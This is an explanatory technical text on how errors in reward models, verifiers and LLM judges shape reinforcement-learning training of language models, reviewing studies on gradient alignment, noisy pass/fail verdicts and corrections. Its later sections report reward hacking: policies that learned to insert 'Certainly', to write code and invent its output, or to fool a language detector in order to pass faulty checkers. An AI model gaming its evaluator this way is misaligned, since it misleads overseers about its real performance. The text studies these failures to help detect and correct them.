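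Most trainers use neither step. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each entry of the update by a running estimate of that entry's recent size. On the first step this turns every entry into roughly +1 or −1, times the learning rate. In the toy case the evaluator's update (0.0075, −0.195, 0.1875) becomes (1, −1, 1), whose inner product with the true gradient (0.21, −0.06, −0.15) is +0.12, so Adam happens to turn a harmful update into a helpful one. It can also do the reverse. If the true gradient is (1, 2) and the evaluator's update is (5, −1), their inner product is 3, but Adam's first step has direction (1, −1), whose inner product with the true gradient is −1.

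A trainer should therefore test the step the optimiser actually takes. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that ratio clipping and KL penalties can also change the update.

### A bias that outlasts the gradient

One helpful step does not guarantee that the next will help. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) shows that, on a smooth objective, training still reaches a point where the true gradient is zero if the bias is never longer than a fixed fraction c < 1 of the true gradient. Training then needs about 1/(1 − c²) times as many updates as it would without bias, or the square of that if sampling noise is the main obstacle. If the bias stayed 63% as long as the gradient, as at the first step of the example, these factors would be 1.6 and 2.7.

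If part of the bias does not shrink along with the gradient, training gets only as far as a region where the true gradient is about as large as that part. On some objectives, it does not get even that far. Ajalloeian and Stich give a minimisation problem whose slope is 1 everywhere to the right of the minimum's neighbourhood. If every gradient estimate there is 2 too low, the estimate is -1 instead of 1, so each step moves the parameter further from the minimum.

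*Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to optimisers with adaptive step sizes. In its experiments, adding a bias that shrank in proportion to n^(−1/4) over n steps did not change the convergence rate.

A trainer using a critic can reduce the bias by running more critic updates between policy updates. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro (2019) use this to derive convergence rates in *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning*. In their navigation test, however, the critic that converged fastest led to a worse final policy than the slower ones.

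### Gradient tests on language models

Singh and colleagues checked whether an inner-product test predicts how training goes. To reward the intermediate steps of a mathematical solution, they cut the solution at five points, sampled continuations from each point, and credited each segment with the change in how often the continuations reached the right answer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they compared the resulting update with a separate estimate of the gradient of accuracy, using only the part of each that no reweighting of whole solutions could produce. The mean cosine was 0.84, but it was −0.01 when they shuffled the step credits within each solution.

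The step reward looks excellent by this test, but accuracy fell when Singh and colleagues added it to GRPO with a high weight. After the same number of updates, accuracy was 12.4 points lower than with ordinary GRPO, whereas with a low weight it was within 3 points. During the high-weight runs, the cosine never fell below 0.969, while accuracy dropped from 25% to 12%. The KL divergence from the starting policy was also about 30 times as large as in the low-weight runs. Singh and colleagues think this fits over-optimisation of the step reward. Updates that were too large could produce the same pattern, as could a fault in the part of the update that the cosine leaves out.

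Their second test takes noise into account. In the bound for a step αu, replace g · u and ‖u‖² by their averages over batches and choose the best α. The guaranteed gain is then

(E[g · u])² / (2L E[‖u‖²]).

Noise lengthens the updates without improving their average direction, so it lowers this number. Per generated token, the test ranked the step-reward variants in the same order as training did. But it overestimated the accuracy they would reach by one to two points, as large as the gains Singh and colleagues were trying to detect.

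For GRPO, a trainer can compare ratings instead of gradients. After GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages of G answers form a vector of length √G. If A comes from the true rewards and Â from the evaluator, then

‖A − Â‖² = 2G (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between true rewards and ratings within the group. With eight answers, the distance is 0 for perfect agreement and 4 for no correlation. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, use this distance to measure the damage from wrong labels, and prove that a larger distance lowers the guaranteed cosine between the two GRPO gradients. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with the policy's own majority answer as the label. Performance rose at first and then quickly deteriorated. When they left out the problems with wrong labels, training stayed stable. When they could afford to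 correct only some of the wrong labels, correcting those with the largest distances helped most.

The raw inner product can be large merely because a gradient is long, while the cosine doesn't depend on length. *GradAlign* (2026) scores candidate training data by gradient alignment. In one experiment, half the candidates had random rewards, and the cosine separated them from the clean half more clearly than the inner product did.

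### Accurate ratings can teach slowly

The covariance factors into three parts:

Cov(r*, r̂) = (correlation of r* and r̂) × (standard deviation of r*) × (standard deviation of r̂).

In the partly correct example, this is 0.70 × 0.44 × 0.28 = 0.086. A policy can therefore improve slowly either because the evaluator's ratings correlate poorly with the true reward or because they barely differ between the policy's answers. Accuracy, the share of pairs the evaluator ranks correctly, does not measure how much the ratings differ.

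Razin and colleagues proved that the second problem alone can stall training. Their result covers any policy that picks each token with a softmax, as language models do. The time such a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the ratings over the starting policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the ratings. It also depends on the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network's derivatives. The proof shows that low variance makes both the gradient and its higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

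The paper's second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly but takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount, because it gives all the likely answers almost the same rating. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises the true reward much faster, because it rates one good answer far above everything else. With 1,000 possible answers, this second model could get as few as 0.2% of the pairs right. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models works faster can depend on the starting policy, since a reward model may give clearly different ratings to the answers one policy produces but similar ratings to those of another.

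All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The second and third also assume a policy with a separate parameter for every answer to every prompt. They are existence results about extreme reward models, so they do not establish how much variance matters among ordinary ones.

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model using RLOO, a policy-gradient method with a leave-one-out baseline. They fitted five reward models to preference labels from ArmoRM, their stand-in for the true reward, and varied the share of comparisons that came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's ratings without changing their order. They first put all the reward models on the same scale, because multiplying all ratings by 10 would multiply the variance by 100 without adding any information.

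| Ratings used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% own-answer comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

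The squeezed evaluator raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the fitted reward models beat ArmoRM itself. With longer training on a fitted reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, as the factored covariance would suggest. The negative correlations come from a handful of evaluators, including, as Razin and colleagues point out, the artificial squeezed one, so they don't mean that accuracy hurts. Among the five fitted reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so their results can't show which of the two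 matters.

A second experiment used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies of up to 3 billion. The best reward model for raising the true reward varied by policy. Ratings with higher variance make a policy learn faster, even when they are inaccurate. RM-Gemma-2B's ratings had the highest variance for every policy and increased the most during training, but they were inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

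Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, found the same two factors in a simpler training method, which samples answers, keeps the successes and trains the policy to imitate them. Suppose a proxy decides what counts as a success. At any one decision, the gain in true reward, as a fraction of the gain from using the true reward, equals

(correlation of proxy and true reward) × (relative spread of proxy) / (relative spread of true reward),

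where the relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the ratings in the partly-correct example are the chances that an answer passes, this comes to 0.70 × 0.61/1.09 = 0.39. One exact round of imitation raises the true reward from 0.4 to 0.59, against 0.88 with the true reward.

The fraction can also exceed 1. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options. One reliably pays about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. Training raised the average payoff more when it counted only payoffs above a fairly high threshold as successes than when it used the actual payoffs, because the reliable option cleared the threshold much more often than the others. With an even higher threshold, mainly the volatile options cleared it, and training lowered the average payoff.

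### Errors that help in the long run

Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on a whole run instead of a single step. They analyse one prompt, exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a softmax policy in which each answer has a fixed list of features. In the simplest case every answer has its own parameter, which grows at the rate

π(y) (r̂(y) − E[r̂]).

A wrong rating is usually harmless if it is still below the policy's average rating. The average only rises during training, so the rating stays below it, and the answer's own contribution to the update always pushes its parameter down. The error can still do harm if the answer shares features with highly rated ones, which can pull it up, or if it is the best answer, which the policy then fails to learn.

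The second benign kind of error is on an answer that the starting policy almost never gives. The factor π(y) keeps the error's influence small, even with exact gradients that take every answer into account. However, the theorem behind this guarantees little over a long run. Suppose the wrong ratings are off by 1, the feature lists have length 1, and we want the final policy to stay within 1% of the one that correct ratings would produce. For one unit of training time, the theorem requires the misrated answers to start with a total probability below about one in a million. For two units, the limit is about four in 100 billion.

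Rating a bad answer above the best one is a familiar harmful error, but giving a bad answer a middling rating can also do harm. If the starting policy gives the bad answer more often than the best one, the bad answer can gain probability and slow training, even though the evaluator ranks the best answer first.

The error that helps is rating a mediocre answer too low. Suppose a policy gives the best answer with probability 0.01, a mediocre one with 0.3 and each of 69 bad ones with 0.01. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively, so the average is −0.44. With correct ratings, the best answer's parameter grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre one's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The mediocre answer gains so much probability that the best answer loses some, even though the best answer's reward is far above average. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer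 nearly every time, the factor π(y) is tiny for all the others and the gradient almost vanishes.

This is the mechanism behind Shang and colleagues' stalling theorem, which covers a policy with one best answer, one mediocre answer and any number of worse-than-average answers. If the best answer's starting probability p is small enough, its probability keeps falling until the policy is almost certain to give the mediocre answer. The policy then needs time of at least order p^(−14/13) to escape. If the evaluator instead gives the mediocre answer the lowest possible rating, the policy gets close to the best answer in time of at most order 1/p. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but slowly, because the exponents are close. For p = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the bounds are about 20,000 and 10,000. The result depends on the two answers having separate parameters.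 If they share features, learning the mediocre answer may not slow down learning the best one.

The inner-product test would reject this beneficial error. If the evaluator rates the mediocre answer at −1 in the example with 71 answers, the first update has an inner product of −0.002 with the true gradient. This update slightly lowers the true reward because it reduces the mediocre answer's probability by more than it increases the best answer's. Training on these ratings still leads to the best answer.

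The stall comes from the ordinary gradient's factor π(y), which the natural gradient removes. With correct ratings, a policy trained with the natural gradient in the same example would give the best answer more often than the mediocre one after 17 units of time. But Razin and colleagues point out that the method requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which is impractical for a language model.

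### Accuracy that ignores benign errors

Shang and colleagues used their categories to build a better accuracy score for reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts an example as wrong whenever the reward model rates a worse answer above the preferred one. Their harm-aware accuracy ignores the mistake if all the worse answers are rated below the policy's average, because such answers rarely gain probability. In the partly-correct example, the misranked answer is rated 0.9 and the average is 0.46, so the mistake still counts. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this score depends on the policy, and computing it requires some sampled answers.

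The experiments used four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Each was trained with 13 different reward models, with three runs per combination, and ArmoRM's scores served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually sacrificed less true reward. But the rank correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy is likely to produce did not consistently help. Scores from RewardBench2, a public benchmark, predicted the increase much less well than scores on the training prompts did.

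One likely reason is that any score based on rankings ignores the size of the gaps, which the covariance includes. Shang and colleagues also suspect that rankings carry too little information about the true reward. A developer choosing between reward models should give little weight to a small difference in either kind of accuracy.

### When to give partial credit

A policy can also stall at mediocre answers when a program computes the reward. Suppose a task has two requirements and an answer is useful only if it meets both. Giving 0.5 for meeting one is then an evaluator error that encourages the policy to produce half-finished answers.

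Shang and colleagues compared two rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They added two instructions to each prompt, such as a rule that the response must start with a verb, and used the same pair throughout a dataset. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model could already follow one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes taught it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work.

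A large difference in starting difficulty doesn't always make the all-or-nothing reward the better choice, though. In some of their other runs with such a difference, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed to learn them with the all-or-nothing reward. An all-or-nothing reward also gives GRPO nothing to learn from if the policy never produces a complete answer. For that situation, Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing did better than using all-or-nothing from the start.

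## Judge the effect of wrong pass and fail verdicts

An all-or-nothing reward turns the evaluator into a checker that passes or fails each answer. A false positive passes a wrong answer, and a false negative fails a correct one. Youden's index J combines the two error rates:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that pass and FNR is the share of correct answers that fail. (It is unrelated to the expected reward J(θ) in the policy gradient.) A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin flip has J = 0. J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than correct ones.

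If the errors are random, meaning they depend only on whether the answer is correct, the sign of J shows whether the update helps. If the errors follow a pattern in the answers, training can ruin the policy even if J starts close to 1.

### Random errors shrink the update

With random errors, a wrong answer passes with probability FPR and a correct one with probability 1 − FNR. Since r* is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one, a single formula covers both:

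E[r̂ | r*] = FPR + (1 − FNR − FPR) r* = FPR + J r*.

To get the expected update, multiply by the score vector and average. FPR is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels like any other constant, which leaves

E[s r̂] = J E[s r*].

For each prompt, the expected update points in the same direction as the true gradient and is J times as long. For example, if a checker passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. For the toy policy that gives a correct answer 30% of the time, the true gradient is (0.21, −0.06, −0.15), and this checker's expected update is (0.147, −0.042, −0.105).

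A checker can have high accuracy but a low J. If the policy is right 10% of the time, a checker that fails every answer is 90% accurate, but its J is 0 and the policy learns nothing from it. A checker that passes 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, though it is only 69% accurate.

Wrong verdicts shrink the expected update without reducing its noise. If the policy is right half the time and the two error rates are equal, half the answers pass whatever J is, so the verdicts vary as much as before. The program then needs about 1/J² times as many answers to estimate the gradient's direction equally well, or 4 times as many at J = 0.5 and 11 times as many at J = 0.3.

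### From one update to a whole run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what these shrunken updates add up to under GRPO. In the simplest case, the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and σ the standard deviation of the verdicts. Correct answers pass more often than wrong ones by J, and GRPO divides by σ, so the expected advantages of the two kinds of answer differ by J/σ. The expected update to the log-odds is p(1 − p) J/σ, and a small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate of η,

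dp/dt = η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)².

Every factor except J is positive, so p rises towards 1 if J is above 0, however small J is, and falls towards 0 if J is below 0. At J = 0, p only drifts at random. Rad and colleagues prove the same for a policy with many correct and many wrong answers, each with its own parameter. They conclude that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome.

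They estimate that training at J = 0.5, as when both error rates are 25%, takes roughly twice as many steps as training with correct verdicts. The slowdown is greater near the end because of σ, the standard deviation of the verdicts. With correct verdicts, σ shrinks as the policy approaches perfection, and GRPO keeps the updates large by dividing by σ. Random errors keep the verdicts varied, so σ stays large and the updates are smaller. With both error rates at 25%, training runs at half the speed it would with correct verdicts when the policy is right half the time, but at only a quarter of that speed when the policy is right 95% of the time.

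To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random. They used no KL penalty, trained for two epochs and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
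| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. Rad and colleagues say two epochs are too few to tell whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

The two checkers with J = 0.3 did not do equally well, which Rad and colleagues take as support for their formula for late training. But that formula predicts that the checker without false negatives should do better, and it did worse. The equation of motion explains the result better. When few answers are correct, a checker that fails 70% of the correct ones passes almost nothing, so σ is small and GRPO's division by σ enlarges the update. At the model's initial success rate of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 for this checker and 0.68 for the one that passes 70% of wrong answers. Under GRPO,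 false positives therefore shrink the update more than false negatives do until the success rate reaches 50%, after which the order reverses. Without the division, the checker's error rates would affect the expected update only through J.

### Why two proofs disagree about the end point

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors lower the success rate to which training converges. Their result differs from the "rate, not fate" result because they include a KL penalty with a fixed weight β, while the "rate, not fate" result assumes no penalty.

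With random errors, the policy maximises J E[r*] − β KL. Dividing by J doesn't change which policy is best, so it also maximises

E[r*] − (β/J) KL.

The errors thus act like a heavier penalty. At J = 0.3, a penalty weight of 0.5 restrains the policy as much as a weight of 1.67 would with a perfect checker.

For a single prompt, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). If the odds start even and β = 0.5, a perfect checker (J = 1) raises them to e², or 7.4 to 1, which is a success rate of 0.88. A checker with J = 0.3 raises them to e^0.6, or 1.8 to 1, which is a success rate of 0.65. GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises both success rates. If the two error rates are equal, El Mansouri and colleagues' recursion gives nearly 1 for the perfect checker and about 0.77 for the checker with J = 0.3.

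When Rad and colleagues add a KL penalty to their equation, they also find that training settles at an intermediate success rate that depends on J, so the two papers agree when they make the same assumption. If the errors are random and J is known, a developer can restore the original end point by multiplying β by J.

How much this matters depends on β. At β = 0.01 and J = 0.3, the odds grow by a factor of e³⁰, so the policy would end up almost always solving even a prompt that it initially solves once in a million attempts. When the penalty is this small, a lasting gap must have another cause, such as too few updates or interference between prompts.

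### Undoing the shrinkage

If the error rates are known, the program can correct the ratings before it uses them. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each verdict with

(r̂ − FPR)/J.

The expected verdict is FPR + J r*, where r* is the true reward, so the expected value of the corrected rating is r*. For example, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM is estimated to pass 2.0% of wrong solutions and fail 39.2% of correct ones, which gives J = 1 − 0.020 − 0.392 = 0.588. The corrected rating is then 1.67 for a pass and −0.03 for a fail. With Dr. GRPO, the expected update again equals the policy gradient of the true reward.

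In standard GRPO, this correction doesn't change any answer's advantage, because subtracting the group's mean removes the FPR term and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor 1/J. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards instead. They calculate it from the variance of the corrected ratings minus the part that the errors add.

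The method was tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by flipping correct verdicts at known rates and training with Dr. GRPO. When no verdicts were flipped, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%.

| FPR, FNR | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
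| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

At J = 0.3, the correction recovers half of what Qwen lost. It cannot recover everything in a run of fixed length, because dividing by J enlarges the noise along with the signal. In two of the Llama runs, the corrected model did better than the one trained on perfect verdicts, which removing bias cannot explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the difference could be chance.

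The results with real reward models are harder to interpret. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B, which improved from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath's ratings and Dr. GRPO. With standard GRPO, the full correction raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.7 points with one reward model and 2.8 with another. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the correction without the new divisor, which should leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. If these runs were equivalent, as the theory implies, accuracy can vary between runs by more than the 2.7 or 2.8 points Qwen gained from the full correction.

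The error rate estimates are another weak point. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems and made wrong solutions by changing numbers in correct ones. A reward model may spot such changes more easily than the policy's own mistakes, which would make the estimated false positive rate too low.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar correction and a second one that requires only the false negative rate. The second changes the weights on the score vectors so that the expected update points in the direction of the true gradient. One such weighting is FNR for a passing answer and FNR − 1 for a failing one. The expected weight is then zero for correct answers and −J for wrong ones. These weights equal the verdict minus the constant 1 − FNR, so for purely random errors they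 amount to a choice of baseline.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. When the checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats, correcting for this rate raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain over an ordinary rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction also failed when Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key, even though they supplied the true error rates. The errors from such a key depend on the question and the answer, so knowing their average rate is not enough to remove them.

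### Whether more compute closes the gap

If random errors only slow learning, more training should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, using two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. They varied the rates of wrong passes and wrong fails from 0 to 50% and sampled 8, 16 or 32 answers per question. More answers always helped, but didn't fully make up for the errors. According to the curve fitted to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results, going from 8 to 32 answers raises accuracy by 7 points, while setting both error rates to 40% lowers it by 18.

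Sampling more answers tests only part of the theory. It makes each update less noisy, but the expected update is still only J times as long as with perfect verdicts, so the policy also needs more or larger updates. Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained every model for one epoch, because the training reward had levelled off by then in preliminary runs. In a further test, 64 answers per question with both error rates at 30% beat 4 answers with perfect verdicts. J is 0.4 in that case, so about 6 times as many answers are needed under the 1/J² rule, and they used 16 times as many.

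Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.01, which is too small to explain a lasting gap under the formula above. It is unclear whether much longer runs would have closed the gap.

They also conclude that false negatives always do harm, while a false positive rate of about 30% helps. Their fitted curve doesn't support this distinction, because it predicts a gain of almost the same size from false negatives when there are no false positives. The curve is a parabola fitted to one run per setting, and both gains may come from forcing that shape on the data. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy was lower, the curve for final accuracy shows false positives doing more harm than false negatives. The equation of motion predicts this for a policy that is wrong more often than right.

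In other experiments with random errors, the loss also depended on the set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, but Gupta and Joshi note that those runs didn't use PPO's ratio clipping. Restoring clipping raised the accuracy of an uncorrected run by about 6 points.

### When prompts share parameters

If J is positive on every prompt, each prompt's expected update points in the right direction, but the sum of those updates may not, because J can differ between prompts.

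Suppose one parameter controls how long the policy reasons before it answers. Raising it improves the success rate on a hard prompt, with a gradient of +3, and lowers it on an easy prompt, with a gradient of −2. The sum is +1, so the policy should reason longer. But if J is 0.2 on the hard prompt and 0.9 on the easy one, the expected update is

0.2 × 3 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.2.

The policy learns to reason less, and its total true reward falls, even though the checker is better than chance on both prompts.

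This can only happen when prompts conflict. If g_i is the true gradient on prompt i, the inner product of the update with the overall true gradient is the sum of J_i g_i · g_j over all pairs of prompts. When every J is positive, this sum can be negative only if at least two prompts have gradients more than 90 degrees apart and J differs between prompts. If J is the same on every prompt, it only rescales the whole update.

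Real checkers' error rates differ between prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free checker that rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Correcting for each prompt's own error rates would restore the true gradient, but El Mansouri and colleagues estimate one pair of rates for the whole dataset, so their correction doesn't remove the reversal.

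Sharing parameters across questions can also help a model improve despite wrong rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, so that J was −1 on those and 1 on the rest. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. The model would have got worse on the flipped questions if each question had its own parameters, but because they share parameters, the correctly rewarded majority presumably outweighed the flipped minority. With half the questions flipped, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, so a majority of correct rewards is not always enough.

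### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer other than its correctness, so the error rates change when the policy changes how often it produces that feature. Suppose a checker's only error is to pass wrong answers that contain a certain word, and 1% of wrong answers contain it. J is then 0.99. If training teaches the policy to use the word in every answer, every answer passes and J falls to 0.

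In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. With accurate verdicts, both models improved from about 20% to 90% correct.

| Checker's error | What the policy did | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula format | Dropped the format | Delay |
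| Fails correct answers written in English | Switched to Chinese (Qwen) or fooled the language detector (OLMo) | Longer delay |
| Passes wrong answers close to the right number | Gave approximate answers | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Began its answers with the word | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Wrote code and invented its output | Collapse |

The false negatives did less damage because the policy could raise its rating only by giving correct answers in a form that the checker accepted. The checker that rejected English failed almost every correct answer at first, yet both models learned the task. False negatives can do lasting harm if the policy has no accepted form to switch to. For example, a checker that rejects every answer in one domain gives the policy nothing to learn from in that domain.

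False positives give the policy an easier way to get a high rating. With the checker that accepted approximate answers, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50. GRPO then provides no further learning signal, so accuracy stays where it was when the shortcut became dominant. Gupta and Joshi report resulting accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

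Egashira and colleagues attribute the gap between these two words to each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. For example, suppose a policy is right 20% of the time overall, 30% of the time when it writes "Certainly" and 5% of the time when it writes "python". Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the conditional advantages are +0.10 and −0.15. Rewarding "Certainly" therefore also reinforces a style of answer that is right more often than average, while rewarding "python" reinforces one that is right less often.

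They checked this by training on many different three-token triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common ones with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Rare triggers usually mattered less. At their batch size of 256, a phrase that the policy uses in one of 10,000 answers turns up about once every 40 steps, so the policy has few chances to be rewarded for it. Rare triggers with a positive conditional advantage could still spread, because the policy learned them along with correct answers, while those with a negative one tended to disappear.

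With these tests, a developer can measure a trigger phrase's conditional advantage on a few thousand graded answers, but only if someone already suspects that phrase.

In another of their experiments, J ranked two checkers in the wrong order. One checker accepted numbers within a certain distance of the right answer on either side. The other accepted them on one side only, so it passed fewer wrong answers at the start and had a higher J, but training on it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that errors on both sides still guide the policy toward the right answer, while errors on one side pull it away.

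Replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger, so the faulty checker passed everything and the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors to be easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the problems, rewarding it either for passing these tests or for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data and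 ran each version for 400 steps with five random seeds.

The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training, but the resulting models were almost as good. On held-out problems, scored with the larger set of tests, they trailed by 0.20 points. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, below the registered limit of 1.5 for calling the difference small. But training added only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the gain.

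The policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set stayed flat, even when Zhang doubled the length of the run. Samples from the untrained model already contained most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests left existing mistakes uncorrected but did not introduce new ones.

These errors are systematic, because a given wrong program passes every time. They seem to have done little harm because no single habit produces them on many problems. A program that wrongly passes three tests on one problem is useless on the next, unlike "Certainly", which earned a reward on every question. On the problem where these errors were most persistent, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. When a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so it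 doesn't favour the wrong ones. The exceptions are groups in which every passing program is wrong, about 12% of the groups with at least one pass.

Zhang could predict which problems would produce errors. Before training, he sampled 16 programs per problem and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On problems where the check found programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

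The larger tests were not perfect either. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded false positives and confirmed that 48% were wrong. The rest included programs that the larger tests rejected unfairly, programs that hit resource limits, and cases he could not resolve. Two other models of similar size showed the same pattern of errors. The results do not cover larger models, which might find shortcuts that work across problems, or agents that can edit the tests.

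### Which kind of error LLM judges make

LLM judges make both random and systematic errors. If a judge gives different verdicts on the same answer, the variation is mostly random. Position bias, the tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first in a comparison, also has a mostly random effect if the program shuffles the order. Both weaken the signal without favouring any kind of answer.

Most other known biases are systematic. Judges tend to give higher scores to long answers, confident claims, tidy formatting and agreement with the user. A policy can easily produce more of these traits, and some of its answers usually have them already, so training can amplify them. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to give higher scores to text that resembles its own, is a partial exception, because it biases the update only when some of the policy's answers to a prompt resemble the judge's writing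 more than others do.

Such a bias does not always ruin the policy. On a task where longer answers are more often correct, rewarding length may help at first and then stall progress. If the policy instead learns to pad its answers or state false claims confidently, the true reward falls.

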